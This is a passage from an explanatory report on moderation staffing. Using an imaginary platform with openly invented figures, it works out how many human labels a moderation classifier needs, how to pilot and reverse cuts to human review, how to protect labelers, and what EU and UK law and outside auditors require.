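As in the earlier backtest, the imaginary platform must keep recall at or above 70%. To find how many labels this takes, the team replays a past year. It hides that year's labels, uses the selection rule to reveal a fixed number each month, retrains the classifier and measures recall on the following month. The team can choose only from items that people have already labeled. If most of those were flagged, the replay can't show how well that number of labels would correct the classifier's confident mistakes.

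The table below shows invented results for the replay. The first row continues the earlier backtest's average decline of two points a month. As before, a labeler judges one item a minute.

| Labels a month | Average recall over the year | Recall in the worst month | Labeling hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 58% | 0 |
| 500 | 74% | 68% | 8 |
| 2,000 | 77% | 74% | 33 |
| 8,000 | 79% | 77% | 133 |

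With 500 labels, recall falls below the limit in the worst month, even though the average looks acceptable, so the team chooses 2,000. The first 500 labels prevent 30 misses each, the next 1,500 prevent six each, and the last 6,000 would prevent one each. Collecting all 8,000 makes sense only if preventing one miss is worth a minute of a labeler's time, which it may well be for child abuse but probably isn't for spam.

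The team could divide the 2,000 labels like this:

| Labels a month | What people label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | Uncertain items that differ from one another | To improve decisions near the threshold |
| 500 | Random items from risky parts of the traffic, whatever their score | To find confident mistakes |
| 300 | Items found by searching for new code words and tactics | To teach the classifier about new violations |
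| 300 | Borderline items that already have one label | To correct wrong labels before training |

No experiment described here establishes the best split, so these numbers are only a starting point. A team facing organised sellers should probably use more of its labels on random items and searches. A team whose labelers often disagree should use more on second opinions.

The team also reserves 4,500 labels a year, enough for three repairs of 1,500 labels each. No alarm in Sandoval and Topcu's simulations required more than 1,500. The reserve averages 375 labels a month, which brings the monthly total to 2,375. Labeling that many takes about 40 hours, roughly a third of one person's monthly labeling time.

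That comes to 475 hours a year, compared with 1,600 hours for estimating prevalence once to within a fifth. Cutting the training labels would save the platform very little. If each of ten languages needed as many labels, the work would take about three full-time labelers, which is still small for a platform that handles 10 million posts a day.

The team should revise the split as results come in. If the classifier usually misses five violations among the 500 random items but misses 20 this month, a new tactic may be spreading. The team should then shift some labels from uncertain items to searches for that tactic, and use the reserve if the searches find more items than the monthly budget can cover.

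## Making the cut in stages and keeping it reversible

Training labels take the imaginary platform about 475 hours a year. If reviewers also check all 8,889 daily flags, at one a minute, that takes about 54,000 hours a year, the work of 36 people. The checks are the work worth cutting, but they also produce labels, and nobody knows in advance how much the classifier depends on them. The team can find out by first cutting the checks in one category, while keeping a comparable part of that category fully labeled.

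### A pilot with a comparison group

The first cut should be in a category where violations are common and mistakes do little harm. Suppose the platform gets 150,000 comments a day on items for sale, of which 3,000 (2%) are spam. With recall at 80% and precision at 90%, the classifier flags about 2,667 comments a day.

From January to March 2027, the team changes nothing and records baseline figures for recall, precision, successful appeals, valid user reports, flags waiting for review, and how often labelers disagree. It also randomly assigns every account to one of two groups and checks that the groups' figures match.

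On 1 April, people stop checking flags in the reduced group, and the classifier removes whatever it flags there. The team retrains that group's classifier on only 300 new labels a month, the number it hopes will be enough permanently. In the full group, people still check every flag, and the team retrains a second copy of the classifier on their decisions. A holiday sale or a new scam could affect spam in one language more than another, so the team doesn't use the simpler comparison of English spam with Spanish spam.

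The two copies must not share labels or new matching-bank entries. Otherwise the reduced group would benefit from the full group's labels, which will no longer exist once the cut covers everyone. Even with this separation, the pilot will probably underestimate evasion. A spammer who finds a gap in the reduced group's classifier can use it on only half the accounts, so spammers have less reason to look for one.

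### How long the comparison must run

Each month, people label 10,000 random comments, half from each group, drawn before either classifier removes anything. About 200 will be spam. The team will learn much more by having both classifiers score all 10,000 comments than by testing each only on its own group, because an unusually hard batch will then affect both.

The table shows how long the team needs for an 80% chance of detecting a constant loss of recall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The last column assumes that the reduced group's classifier also catches 3% of all spam that the other one misses.

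| Loss of recall | Each classifier scores its own group | Both score all the comments |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 580 violations, 3 months | 123 violations, 3 weeks |
| 5 points | 2,180 violations, 11 months | 343 violations, under 2 months |
| 3 points | 5,870 violations, 29 months | 782 violations, 4 months |

A real loss usually starts small and grows. If the reduced group's classifier loses two points of recall a month, as in the earlier backtest, the first method will take more than six months to detect the decline, and recall will have fallen to about 67% by then. The second will detect it in the fourth month, at about 73%. A pilot that ends after six weeks could look like a success only because the classifier had no time to go out of date.

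### Limits and a decision

The team should write down its limits before April, because once the savings start, people will be tempted to explain away bad results. It sets the minimum precision at 85% and checks it each month on 400 flags from the reduced group. If precision fell from the current 90% to 85%, the number of comments the classifier removes in that group that reviewers would have left up would rise from about 133 a day to 200.

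Recall must stay at or above 70%, but the team sets the limit at 75% because the results arrive late. The team averages three months of samples, so its figure is about a month and a half old, and another month may pass before the next test. If recall falls two points a month, it could drop five points in those two and a half months.

Suppose that from April to June, recall is 80% for the fully labeled classifier and 77% for the one with reduced labeling. From May to July, the figures are 80% and 75%. Of the 600 spam comments in the later sample, the fully labeled classifier alone caught 48 and the other alone caught 18, so the gap is five points, plus or minus 2.6. Recall with reduced labeling has reached the limit, so on 2 August the team switches the reduced group to the fully labeled classifier. The switch takes a day.

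Precision was 89%, so the team has no reason to resume checking every flag. It starts a second pilot on 1 September with 1,500 training labels a month instead of 300, which takes 20 more hours. Ending flag checks in the reduced group saves about 670 hours a month, far more than the 167 hours needed for the test sample. If the second pilot stays within its limits for six months, the team can extend the cut to all comments on items for sale and start a new pilot elsewhere.

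### Why reversal takes months after a full cut

Once the cut covers every labeler, no classifier with full human labeling is left to switch back to. Meta's researchers report in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* that training expert reviewers takes a couple of months, and growing a set of expert labels from a few hundred to a few thousand usually takes several months. This is partly because the labels often need several rounds of correction, and each round adds several weeks.

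Suppose the platform needs one month to hire people, two to train them and one to collect and check enough labels. With the two and a half months it already needs to notice the problem, that makes six and a half months. At two points a month, recall could fall by 13 points before the repair, so the platform would have to start rebuilding when recall was 83%. Recall was only 80% before the cut, so a platform in this position can't wait for bad results and then rehire.

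Newer training methods should shorten the delay, since the same researchers often needed only a few hundred expert labels. If policy staff are still there, they can produce that many themselves. This is a good argument for a smaller team, but not for dismissing everyone who can apply the rule.

New reviewers will also lack their predecessors' knowledge of unclear cases. The team may have decided two years ago to allow a certain joke without adding the decision or the reason to the written rule. Before anyone leaves, the team should record its hardest decisions and the reasons for them, then have someone who wasn't involved try to apply that record.

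Removing the labelers leaves a gap in the labeled history that is hard to fill later. People can go back and label old posts, but users will have deleted some of them, and a labeler in 2029 may not know what a phrase meant in spring 2027. The organisation can limit the damage by saving a random sample of items every month, along with each item's classifier score and its probability of being selected, even if nobody labels them yet. Privacy rules may limit how long it can keep them.

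### What to cut last

A pilot would be too slow and too dangerous for severe, rare harms. If a harm appears in one post in a million, finding the 123 violations needed to detect a 10-point loss would require people to label about 123 million random posts. A fair pilot would also withhold new matching-bank entries from half the accounts, which is unacceptable for child abuse images. People should keep judging new material of this kind, while software removes copies of material they have already judged.

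Labelers for languages with little data should also be among the last to go. The organisation has few labels in those languages for testing a substitute, and if its only two Estonian labelers leave, it loses all its labeling experience in Estonian. In *Human Resource Management in Social Media Content Moderation*, Núñez-Cansado and Quintana Gómez found large disparities in the number of moderators per language on big platforms in the EU, so some languages may already have few moderators to cut.

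A new rule has no labeled history, so people should label many cases under it until a couple of months pass without one that requires changing the instructions. People should stay involved in appeals for longer, because appeals correct mistakes that can leave someone without an account or an income. Meta plans to keep people involved in appeals over disabled accounts and in reports to the police.

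### The people who do the labeling

The severe harms on that list include the most distressing to look at. Meta expects AI to take on repetitive reviews of graphic content, and sparing people from that work is a strong reason to automate it. Keeping human labels for these harms would still spare people most of the exposure, because most of it comes from deciding every case, which the labels don't require.

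Suppose reviewers check 1,000 flags for graphic violence a day, or 365,000 a year. If a program made those decisions, people might still label 400 flags a month to measure precision and 300 items a month for training. They would see 8,400 items a year, about 2% as many. Random samples for measuring prevalence would add a lot of labeling but very little graphic material.

The total number of graphic posts that labelers see can fall even as each remaining labeler sees more of them. Suppose someone used to check 400 posts a day, 40 of them graphic. If a model now handles the easy posts and that person checks 400 difficult ones, 200 might be graphic. The organisation should therefore count graphic items per person per day, set a maximum, and mix in harmless work.

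Labelers can also see less of each item. They can start with a blurred or black-and-white image, watch still frames instead of a video, or read a transcript with the sound off, and open the original only if they can't decide. These measures may hide details that matter, so the team should test them on its reference set. A matching bank can spare people from judging the same image twice. Labelers need time away from the queue, access to counseling, and a way to refuse a category without losing pay.

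Losing the job can also harm reviewers, especially contract workers given little notice. A staged cut gives an organisation time to move reviewers to searching for new tactics, writing policy examples or deciding appeals. If it hides its plans, experienced reviewers may hear rumours and leave during the pilot, when the team might still need them. It is fairer to tell reviewers the dates and pay them to stay until the decision is made, and this also helps keep the cut reversible.

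### The legal minimum

The EU's Digital Services Act lets online platforms remove a post without human approval, but staff must supervise the handling of any complaint about the removal. Article 20, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff". It doesn't specify how closely those staff must examine each one.

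Article 42, also in Prighter's text, requires the largest platforms to report how many people moderate in each official EU language, their qualifications, and the training and support they receive. A company may cut all its Finnish-language moderators, but it must report that it has none.

The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. But Wei, Zufall and Jia point out in *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* that the Act doesn't specify which items to test or whose judgements to treat as correct. Like the imaginary platform, a real one could report 99.97% accuracy while missing a fifth of violations.

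Under Britain's Online Safety Act, the regulator, Ofcom, writes codes of practice. Companies may meet their duties in other ways, but following the codes counts as compliance. The code on child abuse images recommends that people review "an appropriate proportion" of the matches found using a matching bank. It sets no percentage, but it ties the amount of review to the technology's accuracy and gives priority to likely false positives. It also recommends that companies record the share they plan to review, how many matches they review and how many false positives they find, and that they check at least every six months that the balance between precision and recall is still appropriate.

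Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) applies similar rules to intimate images shared without consent. If a post is the first to match an unverified fingerprint, the company should review the post before treating it as illegal. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to adopt its intimate-image measures.

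On 16 November, Murray presented codes to Parliament that recommend technology for finding previously unidentified child abuse images (*Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, 2026). Parliament has 40 days to object, and the codes take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues them, so they won't apply before 2027. Matching against a bank of known images can't find new ones, so more companies will need classifiers for this harm and people who can check them.

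The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. High-risk uses include some in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, but not ordinary content moderation, so most moderation classifiers fall outside this duty. After this year's amendments, the high-risk rules won't start until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Leaseurope. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have separate duties to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents.

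None of these laws sets a minimum number of labels. An organisation could obey all of them and still not know its recall.

### Questions for an outside auditor

The Digital Services Act also requires independent audits of the largest platforms. Zornetta (2026) considers this one of the Act's most significant innovations, because outsiders have long been unable to verify what platforms disclose about themselves.

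Published figures need checking. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the first standardized EU reports from eight large platforms with the 630 million moderation decisions the platforms had sent to a public database. All eight had problems with the format, timing, consistency or completeness of their data. X sent almost nothing for the first 56 days of the half-year, and its median delay was 30.9 days. The paper also cites earlier research in which X, Facebook and Instagram reported a great deal of fully automated moderation, while their database entries described the decisions as not fully automated. An auditor who wants to know how much human review remains should therefore ask for internal records as well.

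Even complete counts of automated decisions can't reveal errors. The DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* argues that somebody has to judge whether the decisions were right. The auditor can have independent experts label 400 recent flags in about seven hours, and that many labels is enough to check a claimed precision of 90%. Checking recall takes far more labels, so the auditor will usually have to examine how the organisation measured it.

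| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| How many unflagged items did people label last quarter? | The labels, with each item's score and chance of selection |
| What is recall for each rule and language, and how old is each figure? | Dated test results with margins of error, including the gaps |
| Who decided the correct answers, and had they seen the model's verdict? | Labeling instructions, and experts' agreement with one another |
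| What else changed at the same time as the cut? | One sample labeled under both the old and new rules or procedures |
| Did the comparison group stay separate? | Records of which labels and bank entries each classifier used |
| What result would bring reviewers back? | Limits written before the cut, and decisions made when results came near them |
| How long would it take to restore labeling? | Names of trained people still available, and the date of the last practice run |
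| Who decides complaints in the smallest languages? | Staff numbers, time spent per complaint, and the share of decisions reversed |
| How much graphic material does each labeler see? | Daily counts per person, including people who work for contractors |
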